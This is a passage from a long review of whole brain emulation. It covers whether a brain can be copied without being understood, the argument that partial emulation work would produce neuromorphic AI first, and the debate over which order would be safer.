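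Koene's argument makes a convincing case for knowing what a brain region does, but a less convincing one for knowing how the region does it. People with severe damage to the hippocampus cannot form new memories of events. A tester could therefore check whether an emulation with a model hippocampus forms such memories, without knowing how it stores them.

### Byrnes's eight examples

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that the only promising way to emulate a brain is to reverse engineer it first. He contrasts the source code that would result with and without reverse engineering.

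Without reverse engineering, a typical line of an emulation's code might assign electrical and chemical properties to neuron 782,384,364 and connect it to neuron 935,783,951 through a certain type of synapse. There would be billions of similar lines, and nothing would indicate which ones involved hunger or memory. If the brain had been reverse engineered, the code would look like an unusually complicated machine learning program. Programmers could read its learning algorithms, and its variables would have meaningful names like "prediction error vector". The scan would supply the trained values, which would be huge tables of unreadable numbers encoding one person's experiences, beliefs and desires.

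Both projects would start by mapping a human connectome, which Byrnes considers the slow and expensive part. One team would then measure neurons in the laboratory until it had an input–output rule for each kind. The other would work out how the brain operates, and if it found that the scan had missed something essential, it would go back and measure that too. Byrnes doubts the first plan because of eight cases:

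| Case | Difficulty for someone modelling cell by cell |
|---|---|
| Oxytocin pulses during suckling | The cells coordinate without synapses between them |
| Taste aversion | A cell's response depends on events hours earlier |
| Three-neuron synapses in the thalamus | One of the neurons sends its output from a dendrite |
| Small circuits in crustaceans and eyes | Decades of work have not fully explained them |
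| The worm *C. elegans* | No model reproduces all of its behaviour |
| Storage in the cell nucleus | Changes in gene activity can permanently alter a neuron |
| Glia in the brain's daily clock | Their gene activity changes over hours and affects movement |
| Metabotropic receptors | They set off chemical chains that can change almost anything in the cell, quickly or slowly |

The crustacean circuit has only about 30 neurons, and biologists have its complete wiring. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed the lobster's version among the few neural systems whose models were not far simpler than the systems themselves. But *The Idea of the Brain*, a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes, reports that biologists still cannot fully explain how the circuit works, partly because the same neuron can behave very differently in different animals. Byrnes had not checked that account himself.

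### How oxytocin cells fire together

The oxytocin case shows how long it can take to reproduce a simple behaviour with a model of the cells. When young rats suckle, the mother releases milk intermittently. *Beyond lactation*, a 2026 review, describes how Wakerley and Lincoln recorded the neurons responsible, which make the hormone oxytocin, in the 1970s. The neurons jumped together from about 5 spikes a second to about 100. Each burst of spikes lasted one to three seconds, and about ten seconds later the pressure in the mammary gland rose. Several minutes passed before the next burst.

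Nobody could say what synchronised the cells, because neither synapses nor electrical junctions joined them. Experiments then showed that oxytocin released among the cells played a part, but this oxytocin did not come from synapses, and spikes did not control its release. According to Gareth Leng, one of the neuroscientists who worked on the problem, explaining this took another twenty years.

Rossoni, Feng and colleagues (2008) reproduced the bursts in *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network*. The cells in their model release oxytocin from their dendrites, which in the usual account only receive signals. *Bifurcations of Emergent Bursting in a Neuronal Network*, a follow-up from 2012, describes a simple version with 48 cells. Each cell has two dendrites, and the 96 dendrites lie in 12 bundles of eight. The cycle goes like this:

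1. Suckling adds to the stores of oxytocin that are ready for release in the dendrites.
2. The stores grow between bursts, although ordinary spikes use some of them up.
3. Once the stores are large enough, oxytocin from one cell excites the others in its bundle, which release more. Each cell belongs to two bundles, so the excitation spreads through the whole network.
4. The burst runs the stores down, and they start to fill again.

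The model also explains some odd experimental results. Extra spiking between bursts can delay the next one, because it uses up the stores. Injecting GABA, which inhibits the cells, can trigger bursts in a suckled rat that was not producing them, because quieter cells save their oxytocin. Researchers were still learning about these cells in 2019, when Popescu, Buraei and colleagues reported in *Lactation induces increased IPSC bursting in oxytocinergic neurons* that lactation also increases bursts of inhibitory input to them.

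Byrnes points out that anyone who knows about the reflex can imitate it with one rule: release a pulse every few minutes while the young suckle. Researchers took decades to get the same result from the properties of the cells, although the cells are unusually easy to reach and the researchers knew exactly what they wanted to explain. A team that copied the brain blindly might not notice that the pulses were missing.

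However, the facts that biologists lacked were all low-level, such as where the cells release oxytocin and what makes the stores grow. Such facts belong in the roadmap's database, and a model with a complete database would have produced the pulses even if nobody knew what they were for. The case is evidence that people discover gaps in the database by noticing that a known behaviour is absent. It doesn't suggest that they would learn much about intelligence in the process, since the knowledge that led them to correct the model was that a certain gland needs a pulse of hormone every few minutes.

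### Taste aversion and hidden variables

A new taste leaves slow molecular traces in the insular cortex, so a scientist could measure a neuron there carefully and still infer the wrong rule for its behavior. In *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association in the insular cortex*, Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found that the longer, weaker trace forms only if the shorter, stronger one does, and that a particular chain of molecules maintains only the stronger one.

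Suppose that a modeller wants a rule for how much a synapse in this region changes, Δw, and measures only the cell's voltage *v* and its current input *I*:

Δw = f(I, v)

Two rats now receive the same nausea signal, and their neurons are at the same voltage. One rat tasted something new two hours ago and the other did not, so the synapse changes in the first rat but not in the second. No function *f* can fit both results. The correct rule has to include the molecular trace, *m*:

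Δw = f(I, v, m)

A modeller who doesn't know about *m* will see only unexplained scatter in the data. Averaging over more cells would make the rule more precise but no more correct. Biologists knew to look for a trace that lasts for hours because rats can connect a taste with sickness that comes hours later.

An emulated scientist could manage without taste aversion. But Byrnes suspects that similar slow processes affect ordinary thinking, since people seem to recall an idea they used three hours ago more easily than one they last used yesterday. He remembers reading about a possible mechanism but could not find the paper, so this part of the argument is a guess.

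### Characterising every type of cell

Hanson's answer to such cases is that engineers need only a good signal-processing model of each type of brain cell. He told Horgan that they would not have to know why the cells' behaviour works "at higher levels of organization". He expects the models to be fairly simple because a cell should keep its signals separate from the rest of its chemistry. Lee replied that finding out which signals matter is already a way of understanding the brain. This part of their disagreement is mostly about what counts as understanding, because Hanson never denied that someone must understand the cells. How many cell types there are and how long each takes to characterise are factual questions.

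Byrnes thinks the brain may contain about as many kinds of peculiar component as kinds of circuit. If so, engineers would save no work by studying components instead of circuits. He estimates there are at most a few thousand kinds of circuit, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the whole brain and body. This limit is loose, since genes can act in a vast number of combinations, but surveys of the mouse brain have also found a few thousand types of neuron. A large programme could characterise that many if each took one laboratory a year, but it would need tens of thousands of laboratory-years if each took as long as the oxytocin cells did.

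Hanson told Horgan that the technologies needed for brain emulation would probably be good enough within about a century. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, he allows up to a thousand years for people to understand in detail how individual brain cells handle signals.

At the 2023 emulation workshop, David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known as davidad, presented a much faster plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. People often group him with Hanson, but he doubts that a list of cell types would be enough to copy a brain. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, he rejects the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's suggestion that there are only a few hundred types, which a computer could recognise by shape. Much of what a person remembers may depend on the density of receptors at each synapse, which can differ between cells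 of the same type.

Dalrymple argues that people think and react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse much further than across a synapse, so other fast signals must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across membranes, so he concludes that a model should need only the membranes, the synapses and the proteins embedded in them. He would measure dozens of these proteins throughout the brain and train a machine learning system to turn the labelled map into equations, without anyone having to know what any circuit was for.

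To train and test that system, he would use organoids, which are small, lab-grown clumps of human brain tissue. An organoid can be thin enough for a microscope to record all of it while it is alive. Researchers would then scan the same organoid and see whether a model built from the scan predicts the recorded activity. This is a practical way to check the cell models, but an organoid has no behaviour, so the test could not reveal a missing function such as the oxytocin reflex.

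The argument from speed also covers only fast responses. Taste traces and oxytocin stores change over minutes or hours, and learning happens over similar periods. Dalrymple accepts much of this and says an upload made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form new memories. It would in effect be a model of a person with frozen weights, which might answer questions in a field it already knew but could not spend a month mastering a new one.

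### Imitating a brain from recordings

Training a network on brain recordings might avoid the need to understand either the cells or the circuits. Gwern's *WBE and DRL* describes a method called brain imitation learning and credits the idea to a pseudonymous commenter, starspawn0. Researchers would record many people's brain activity while showing them the same images. They would then train one network to match each person's activity in turn, adjusting its weights slightly each time. Training on many people should teach the network what their brains have in common rather than any one person's peculiarities.

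Early experiments used eye movements or EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, as extra training data for ordinary networks. Gwern was surprised that this worked at all, but suspected that extra conventional data would usually have helped more. Gwern also thought imitation could quite plausibly lead to AGI long before anyone emulated a brain, because it would avoid the enormous job of scanning one.

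At the 2023 workshop, a group that included Gwern proposed to imitate an individual animal, which they called lo-fi uploading. One member explained in the comments on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that they agreed with Byrnes about how hard a cell-by-cell model would be, and so decided to do without one. Foresight Institute gives the cost as around $10 million. The plan is roughly as follows:

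1. Keep a mouse in an enclosure full of cameras and sensors, and record its whole life.
2. Build a virtual copy of its body and surroundings.
3. Train a network to control the virtual body until it behaves as the mouse did.
4. Give the mouse and the network new tasks, and compare their reactions.
5. Scan the mouse's brain, and train a second network to predict the first network's weights from the scan.

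AI developers call the underlying method distillation, and often use it to train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Enough examples of a system's behavior indirectly reveal much of its structure. The digital twin of the mouse visual cortex is a modest success of this kind, since it predicts how neurons respond without using data on their wiring.

Like the language model trained on a diary, an imitation would lack anything that did not affect its data. It would miss any memory the person never recalled during the recordings, even if their synapses still held it. The fifth step might recover that memory from the scan, but nobody has shown that a network can read memories from a scan. Recordings also miss much of the activity deep in the brain, where hunger, pain and hormones help determine what a person wants. A network trained mainly on recordings from the surface of the cortex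 might therefore copy a person's knowledge better than their motives.

Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher who took part in the dialogue about Dalrymple's plan, worried that training could produce a system that resembles a human from the outside but works differently inside, and so acts unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Predictions from a model built from the brain's physical causes are better grounded, because the same causes operate in both familiar and unfamiliar situations.

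By the roadmap's definition, a lo-fi upload would be a simulation, not an emulation, but it could still be a capable AI. Netholabs, a British start-up, is already collecting long recordings of brains and natural behaviour, and hopes eventually to learn how the quality of an emulation improves with more data. If imitation worked well enough, brain research could lead to AI before anyone had understood or copied a brain.

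### What the known cases favour

The fruit fly provides the best evidence that a brain can be copied before it is understood. Shiu's model took no account of what most of the circuits were for, yet its results corrected what biologists believed about the Ir94e taste neurons.

But the modellers still relied on knowing what parts of the fly's brain do. Shiu's team tuned their model using the fly's known response to sugar, and Lappalainen's team had to know that the circuit they modelled detects motion. Minnick's team could stop their virtual fly from confusing smells because earlier experiments had shown how many Kenyon cells a smell activates.

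In the worm, the main obstacle to emulation seems to be missing facts about the parts, not ignorance of their purpose. Barry Bentley, who studies signalling outside synapses, told the Foresight Institute workshop that synapses join only about 1 per cent of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity is correlated. Shared input could explain some of the other correlations, but signals missing from the wiring map probably explain some too.

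The cases support Koene and Byrnes's view of how the work will go in practice. The successful models all depended on some prior knowledge of what a circuit should do, and their makers often used that knowledge to find errors. But the cases do not establish that builders must know the brain's algorithms. A builder can catch a mistake by knowing how many cells should respond to a smell, which is far less than they would need to know to design an intelligent machine.

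Learning is the important exception. Minnick's team could write a learning rule for the mushroom body only because biologists had already discovered what dopamine does there. The equivalent rules for the human cortex would count as low-level facts in the roadmap's scheme, so even builders with no interest in theory would have to find them. They are also what a designer of neuromorphic AI would most want to know. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes expects people who try to emulate a brain to learn enough about its learning algorithms to build brain-like AGI before the emulation is ready. Even if the rules turned out to be too tangled for anyone to explain, a programmer could try running them in a different network.

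### An experiment that could decide

Participants in the 2023 workshop proposed several tests. In one, called the neural pretty-printer, modellers would take an artificial network that performs a known computation, convert it into realistic model neurons and generate a fake brain scan. They would then see whether their software could recover the original computation. Foresight Institute estimates that this would cost $750,000 and take six months. The modellers would know the correct answer in advance, but the fake tissue would contain only the biology they had thought to include, so the test could not reveal unexpected mechanisms such as the release of oxytocin from dendrites.

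Another group wanted to spend between $550,000 and just under $1 million to upload the simplest living set of neurons it could find and check whether a memory survived. Memory is a better test than a reflex because the modellers cannot rely on wiring that every member of the species shares. But if they know what the animal learned, they may adjust the model, even unintentionally, until its output matches.

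A decisive experiment would therefore compare models built with and without knowledge of what the circuits do. One laboratory would train flies to approach some smells and avoid others, record the activity of their neurons, and then preserve their brains and map them with molecular labels. A second laboratory would receive the maps and the measured properties of each cell type, but would not be told what the flies had learned or what any circuit does. It would build a model of each fly and predict how that fly had reacted to each smell, what happened when experimenters switched off chosen neurons, and how the fly responded to further training. A third laboratory would do the same with full knowledge of the circuits.

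If the second laboratory did as well as the third, copying a brain would not require understanding it, at least in a fly. If only the third succeeded, its notes would show what knowledge it had needed, and whether that knowledge concerned what the circuits do or how they learn. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* recommends judging models by similar measures, namely neural activity, behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference.

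## The argument that partial emulations would yield neuromorphic AI first

Even if engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, they will have partial copies for years before a complete one. Many people who study the subject expect someone to use that partial work to build AI. If they are right, a programme to emulate the human brain would lead to neuromorphic AI first, and the emulation might come too late to matter.

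### Where the claim came from

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted such spin-offs among the reasons to take emulation seriously, because partial results would be useful in pattern recognition, AI and brain-computer interfaces. They did not predict whether AI or emulation would come first, but they wrote that anyone who came to understand the brain at a high level could probably use that knowledge to create AI, and that some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation would then disappear.

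Three years later, the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied the risks of AI, published a report on a two-day workshop that followed the 2011 Singularity Summit. According to the report, neuromorphic AI would probably come before whole brain emulation.

Bostrom set out a fuller sequence in September 2014, in an article for The Conversation. Work on emulation would first "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI". Later it would produce a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind, and only after that a copy that kept the original person's beliefs, desires and personality. Researchers already knew that the brain is a neural network that learns by reinforcement and processes perceptions in a hierarchy. Bostrom thought that with just a few more basic principles like these, someone might be able to build a neuromorphic AI without getting the biology right.

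A survey from about the same time suggests that AI researchers also expected more from borrowing the brain's algorithms than from copying whole brains. Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose several. PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, reports 170 replies from 549 people. Of these, 42 per cent chose algorithms discovered through computational neuroscience, and 29 per cent chose whole brain emulation. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, notes for an online group that read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, 46 per cent of the respondents from AGI conferences chose emulation, but none of the most-cited AI researchers did, though only 29 of them replied. The survey didn't ask which approach would come first, and only 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks,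 the basis of today's leading AI.

### An argument in four premises

The claim depends on four premises:

1. Emulating a brain takes many kinds of data and knowledge, and some are much harder to get than others.
2. Some of the easier ones would help AI developers even without the rest.
3. AI developers can fill the remaining gaps with parts of their own design, but the makers of an emulation cannot.
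4. The useful results will reach people who want to build AI, and they will use them.

Timing matters too, because an AI takes time to build even when its designers have what they need. The lead that neuromorphic AI would have over emulation is

lead = (T_all − T_enough) − (D_AI − D_emulation)

Here T_all is the date when researchers have everything an emulation needs, and T_enough is the date when they have enough for neuromorphic AI. D_emulation and D_AI are how long each then takes to build, including any time for the results to spread.

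Suppose that researchers know enough to build neuromorphic AI in 2045 and enough to build an emulation in 2060. If the AI takes six years to build and the emulation two, the AI arrives in 2051 and the emulation in 2062. But if neuromorphic AI is impossible without knowing how the cortex learns, and researchers don't discover this until 2059, the AI arrives in 2065, three years after the emulation. These dates are invented, but they show that the order depends heavily on when researchers gain the knowledge that neuromorphic AI requires.

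The most detailed defence of the argument dates from 2026. It defines partial emulation broadly, to include any working model of something that makes human brains powerful, along with the methods for building one. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would qualify, because the model does not have to talk, think or learn.

### Parts of unequal difficulty

The 2026 version of the argument relies heavily on a spectrum of difficulty. Brains and their parts differ in many ways, and each difference makes some things far easier to measure or model than others:

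| What varies | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the brain | A fly's, with about 139,000 neurons | A human's, with 86 billion |
| Location | The surface of the cortex | Regions deep in the brain |
| Speed | Changes in voltage over milliseconds | Changes in gene activity over hours or days |
| Uniformity | Circuits that repeat across the cortex | Small groups of cells with specialised jobs |
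| Rarity | Common types of cell | Types with few examples to study |
| Cost of simulation | Neurons as single points | Neurons with all their proteins |

More money and effort would improve models of each part of the human brain, but probably wouldn't complete them all at the same time. For a long time, researchers would have good models of some parts and poor models of others. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly argued that scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating the result are unlikely to mature at the same time if they develop fairly independently.

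A participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group gave a reason to expect a sudden jump instead. Most technologies improve gradually because people have to invent each improvement, whereas emulation would copy a design that already exists. The participant compared this to having an advanced civilisation's nanotechnology locked up nearby. People could improve their lock-picking tools for years without gaining any nanotechnology, then get all of it when the lock opened.

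This analogy is weak because scientists learn about the brain in pieces, before they can scan all of it. They had a complete map of the worm's nervous system decades before one of the fly's brain, and they have mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex but not a whole mouse brain. An emulation could still start working suddenly when its builders supplied the last missing fact, but other people would already have the earlier facts.

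Testing on animals also produces partial results. Any sensible project would emulate a mouse before a person, and a mouse emulation that could learn would contain the mouse's learning rules. An AI developer could enlarge it. Matching the human cortex would take about 1,800 times as many neurons as the mouse cortex model that ran on Fugaku had. Nobody knows whether a mouse cortex that large would be intelligent, and the differences between mouse and macaque neurons suggest that a primate's cortex is more than an enlarged mouse's. But the developer could change the design and train it, and would not need it to resemble any animal.

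### Which parts would be useful alone

A reader of the Singularity Institute's report objected that a model of neurons is far from being an AI. The reader compared the role of neurons in neuromorphic AI to that of transistors in ordinary AI. Engineers had good transistors for decades before anyone could write a program that held a conversation, so good model neurons might not help much in building neuromorphic AI.

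Another reader replied that the comparison underrates neurons, because evolution shaped them to produce intelligence, whereas nobody designed transistors for that. The reader added that engineers have a working example of how to connect neurons, and that some of the brain's subsystems are simpler than the whole and so easier to copy first.

Existing simulations support the objection for single cells. The Blue Brain Project modelled neurons in great detail, and Lu's group simulated as many neurons as a human brain has, but neither produced anything intelligent. An accurate model of one neuron therefore seems less useful than claimed in the 2026 argument. The reply is more convincing for a whole circuit with its learning rules, because engineers would then have some of the brain's organisation as well as its components.

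Steven Byrnes, who argued that emulation requires reverse engineering, also objects that a connectome of the cortex mostly records the equivalent of a machine learning system's trained weights, not its learning algorithm. It shows what an animal has learned but gives only indirect evidence of how the animal learned it. An AI developer would want the learning algorithm, since large language models are already very good at using existing knowledge.

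He also thinks a bigger map of the cortex would add little to what AI developers can already learn. In his view, the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, so a small sample reveals most of the design. Neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and MICrONS has mapped the wiring of a cubic millimetre of it in detail. If that is not enough to work out the algorithm, a map of the entire cortex might not be either.

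He expects a whole-brain map to be much more useful for the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep regions that control innate drives such as hunger and, he believes, the social instincts behind compassion. They contain a few thousand groups of neurons with different functions, and by his estimate researchers characterise about ten a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would show researchers which groups to study first, though not what each group does.

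This is a good argument that mapping is less useful to AI developers than other parts of an emulation project. It doesn't apply to the project as a whole, because a builder who wants an emulation that learns must also discover the update rules. Byrnes accepts that an organisation aiming at a true human emulation would produce powerful AI methods before it succeeded, and defends only certain kinds of mapping.

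Builders might try to avoid the problem by leaving out the learning rules, as Dalrymple's uploading plan would. The resulting frozen-weights model of a person might be accurate for 30 seconds or a minute, but not for ten minutes. According to the 2026 argument, such a model would be about as useful as a large language model, so the builders would have given up most of what they wanted from an emulation. Some supporters of emulation hope that many short runs could divide a long task and share their results. But each run would still start with the knowledge the person had when scanned, and could pass on new ideas only in messages.

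A further objection is that complete data about a brain might be as hard to interpret as a large language model. Engineers can read every weight and activation in such a model, yet have no general theory of how it thinks. But if a simulated piece of cortex learned faster than existing software, a developer could copy the code and train it on something else without such a theory.

### Filling the gaps with artificial parts

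The best reason to expect neuromorphic AI first is that an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own causal processes, whereas an AI only has to work. Eth argues that if developers of neuromorphic AI didn't know how the brain performs a task, they could write a different algorithm for it.

For example, suppose that researchers discover how the cortex learns but not how the hypothalamus determines what is rewarding. An emulation with an invented reward system might learn well, but it would not want what a person wants, so it would fail as a copy. For an AI developer, a reward system written by programmers might be adequate. It could give points for correct proofs or working software, and the developer would not need to study how the brain makes food or friendship rewarding.

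The makers of an emulation could also use machine learning to fill gaps, but according to the 2026 argument, this would turn their project into a source of neuromorphic AI. It is easier to train a model to be useful than to be human, because checking whether a program solves a problem is much easier than checking whether it solves the problem as a particular brain would. A team that trained the missing parts for performance might produce a system that behaved like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverged, because its learning methods were not human. AI developers could see that the combination worked and improve it without trying to preserve its resemblance to a person.

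The force of this criticism depends on what the team trains the model to do. Lappalainen's group trained a fly model to detect motion, which is a useful task. The digital twin of the mouse visual cortex learned to predict neural recordings, and it is a tool for neuroscience rather than a better vision system for AI. Zanichelli and colleagues want to train models to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which is closer to the mouse example. Such training would still produce knowledge about neurons that AI developers could use, but it wouldn't reward the model for being capable.

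AI developers must still make the borrowed and invented parts work together. A learning rule from the cortex may depend on signals from the thalamus or on precisely timed bursts of dopamine, and a crude substitute could stop it from working. No source gives a good estimate of how much of the brain's design an AI would need before developers could replace the rest with their own inventions. If it would need nearly all of the design, T_enough would be close to T_all, and neuromorphic AI would have little or no lead.

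### Collecting the connectome early

Byrnes thinks that mapping complete human connectomes before anyone understands the brain's learning algorithms could narrow the gap, even if AI developers need much less than emulators do. The slowest physical work of emulation would already be done, so once researchers understood the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI, they would also be almost ready to emulate a brain. He still expects AGI to come first, but emulation might follow soon after. With very good secrecy and some luck, the people who held this knowledge might even have a few years in which only emulations existed.

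The map has to come first because AI developers can use the learning algorithms without it. Suppose researchers discover the algorithms in 2045 and mapping a human brain takes ten years. If mapping starts that year, AI developers get at least a ten-year head start on emulation developers. If mapping is finished by then, both groups can start on their software at the same time.

Byrnes gives several reasons why the emulation might still take years longer:

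- The natural way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may differ from the way neurons run them. Emulators would then have to translate a person's memories into a new format, perhaps with losses.
- Researchers may understand most of the brain for a long time before they understand the rest. They could use artificial substitutes in an AI during that period, but not in an emulation.
- The scan may lack something essential, such as information stored in gene activity.
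- An adult's brain has learned to control a particular body and might adapt badly to a different one.

The third problem is particularly serious for a map made early. Nobody yet knows which molecules a scan needs to label, so a project that scans first has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it must scan another brain, because the first scan destroys the original. Cost is also an obstacle. Even the most favourable calculation from Payne's figures puts a human connectome at $12 billion, and a funder would have to pay that long before anyone knew whether the map was good enough.

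In 2023 Byrnes thought it "not crazy" to hope for human connectomes in the 2030s if all went well, which he called a weak claim. A software engineer in the Princeton group that led the fly brain mapping replied that even a mouse connectome within a decade was somewhat optimistic. More recently Byrnes has suggested 2040 for a bare-bones human connectome, or 2050 or later if money is short or the technology proves difficult. So a tie also requires that nobody discovers the cortex's learning algorithm for at least another 15 years or so.

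### Whether the results would spread

So far, results in this field have spread quickly because researchers publish them. Eon built its virtual fly largely from other groups' published models, and Minnick's team reused Shiu's equations on a new map. Neither needed the original researchers' cooperation.

Some organisations are already looking for such results. Flourish, a company with about $500 million, wants to collect data at several scales to help discover the brain's core algorithm, according to one of its neuroscientists. Astera Neuro has a similar plan and similar funding. If emulation researchers found a cheaper way to measure how synapses change, both organisations would have an obvious use for it.

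Doing all the work in secret could prevent this. Byrnes allows that a giant, perfectly secret project with unlimited time could reach emulation first, but he doesn't expect one. The project would need specialists in microscopy, chemistry, neuroscience and computing, and would have to keep their discoveries private for many years. At current speeds, scanning a human brain in five years would take tens of thousands of electron microscopes, and the manufacturers would notice the orders. Even if no technical details leaked, employees could take their skills elsewhere, and the news that something had worked would encourage others to try it.

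Commercial secrecy is more plausible for individual steps. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a firm was unlikely to invest in emulation unless it expected to own what it developed, so patents or trade secrets might slow the spread of results. But a firm that needs revenue during decades of research would have reason to sell useful partial results, and AI developers would be natural customers.

The project could also try to copy the brain without extracting any general principles from it, and disband without publishing anything if the copy failed. However, a machine that can copy a whole human brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, and could probably have done so much earlier. Most ideas for making emulation practical, such as simplifying the neurons or training a model to fill in missing values, also involve working out which features of the brain matter, so a team that refused to do any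 of this would probably never finish.

Some supporters of emulation think the leaks would make no difference, because AI companies are already making rapid progress without copying brains. But a supporter who hopes emulation would still matter to AI development has to believe that human brains can do something valuable that AI cannot. A project that reproduced this ability in a computer would give AI developers something new, possibly well before the emulation was complete. If brains have no such ability, the leaks would be harmless, but the emulation would also contribute little to AI.

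The defender of the argument in 2026 concedes that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and says this is because neuroscientists have not yet learned much that AI developers could use.

### Nanoscale probes

Eth agrees that work on emulation often helps neuromorphic AI but thinks certain technologies would help emulation more. His main candidate is the nanoscale neural probe, a hypothetical device small enough to measure activity inside and between living cells. Many probes could work in parallel throughout the brain. He considers emulation unlikely without them because much of the brain's processing takes place inside cells, and microscopes that need dead tissue cannot observe it as it happens. Neuromorphic AI might manage without them by using general principles that neuroscientists had learned in other ways.

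He allows that the probes would also give neuromorphic AI an advantage over de novo AI. Even so, he thinks they could make neuromorphic AI less likely to come first, because it is probably in a closer race with emulation than with de novo AI. The following dates are invented to illustrate the argument:

| Type of AI | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic AI | 2050 | 2045 |
| Whole brain emulation | 2053 | 2043 |
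| De novo AI | 2070 | 2070 |

The probes bring both brain-based technologies forward, but emulation by twice as much, so it overtakes neuromorphic AI. If de novo AI were due in 2030 instead, it would come first with or without the probes.

Eth's assumption that the race between emulation and neuromorphic AI is close conflicts with the spectrum of difficulty. If the last parts of the brain are much harder to model than the first useful ones, neuromorphic AI could arrive decades before emulation, and speeding up emulation by five years would not change the order. The probes would also record how synapses change as an animal learns, which designers of neuromorphic AI most need to know. Eth's own map of the technologies shows the probes contributing to neuroscience in general, so they might speed up neuromorphic AI as much as emulation.

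Nobody has built such probes for a whole brain, and the similar idea of neural dust is speculative even for mice. Eth's proposal is more useful as an example of how to influence which comes first, by finding a technology that emulation needs and neuromorphic AI does not, than as a practical plan. Byrnes's early connectome is more practical because mapping doesn't require inventing a device from scratch.

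Eth also thinks that faster computers could favour emulation, because it has to simulate many details that neuromorphic AI leaves out. But faster computers would make it easier to create AI by brute force, without understanding how it works, so he considers their overall effect on safety uncertain.

### Why the order seemed to matter for safety

Much of the interest in which type comes first stems from a belief that neuromorphic AI would be the most dangerous of the three. Bostrom compared its makers to students who copy a classmate's exam answers and so learn less than those who work them out. People who put together pieces of the brain might create a powerful system without understanding its goals. Eth describes the relationship between safety and similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve, though it isn't based on data. The curve starts with de novo AI, whose designers can at least try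 to build something they understand. Safety falls as AI copies more of the brain's messy design without its compassion, then rises to its highest point at a faithful emulation, which would have human values.

The case for emulation is that people already know a good deal about human minds. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports that the vast majority of participants at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. The abstract suggests three reasons. Psychology could help people choose whom to scan and design institutions for emulations. Many copies of fast emulations could monitor later, less human AI. Emulations could also do more thinking for each unit of computing power, so they might develop a deep theory of AI instead of relying on brute force.

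Bostrom raises doubts about this in his book, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a later set of notes from the same reading group. Once someone modifies an emulation, knowledge of ordinary people is a poorer guide to its behaviour. Copying a person's values might take a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to work, and human values are not always good. The world would also probably have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one, first to emulations and later from emulations to more powerful AI. Eth replies that the second transition would be safer if intelligent and ethical emulations managed it. Bostrom leaves it unclear whether promoting emulation is good on balance, but considers it more attractive to someone who doubts that humans can learn to control AI, worries less about neuromorphic AI, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time.

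The 2011 workshop's participants estimated only a 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first, but they still concluded that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. Their deciding reason was that doing so would probably bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare for it. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how opinions were gathered and called the conclusion a current best guess. The conclusion is compatible with the 2009 poll, because a person can think that emulation would be the safest kind of AI to get first and still oppose research that would probably produce another kind.

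The 2026 version of the argument goes further and calls emulation research harmful by default. It estimates that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems would do more harm than good, and that most serious projects would end up somewhere in that range. In simplified form, the research is worthwhile only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

where *p* is the chance of completing an emulation before someone misuses the partial results, *B* is the benefit of doing so and *H* is the harm otherwise. If the benefit were ten times the harm, *p* would have to exceed 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the answer also depends on how likely dangerous AI is without the research.

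Byrnes agrees with much of this but would make an exception for connectomics. He thinks it has only a small chance of speeding up AI and a good chance of revealing how the brain produces compassion, which might help developers give an AI similar motives. His critic replies that people have often justified risky AI research by promising safety benefits, and that funders have been bad at judging which promises were sound.

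According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023), trying to develop emulation before AGI makes sense only if AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and the effort would not create other risks. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) again presented emulation as a promising route to software that shares human values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which is much more sceptical, finds no clear reason to trust emulations more than AI and argues that most of their value depends on a global moratorium on AI that lasts until emulation is ready.

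## What AI has taken from brain research so far

The spill-over argument predicts that AI developers will use partial knowledge of the brain once it is good enough. They have had such knowledge for decades, so what they have borrowed so far gives some idea of how much detail they need and how much it helps.

The most important idea AI has taken from brain research, the artificial neuron, is also the oldest. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network that learned to classify patterns by adjusting the strengths of its units' inputs. Today's leading AI still consists of networks of weighted units, an idea that needed only the most elementary biology.

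### Convolutional networks

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing them bars of light. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to an edge at their preferred angle anywhere within a larger area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives input from many simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places.

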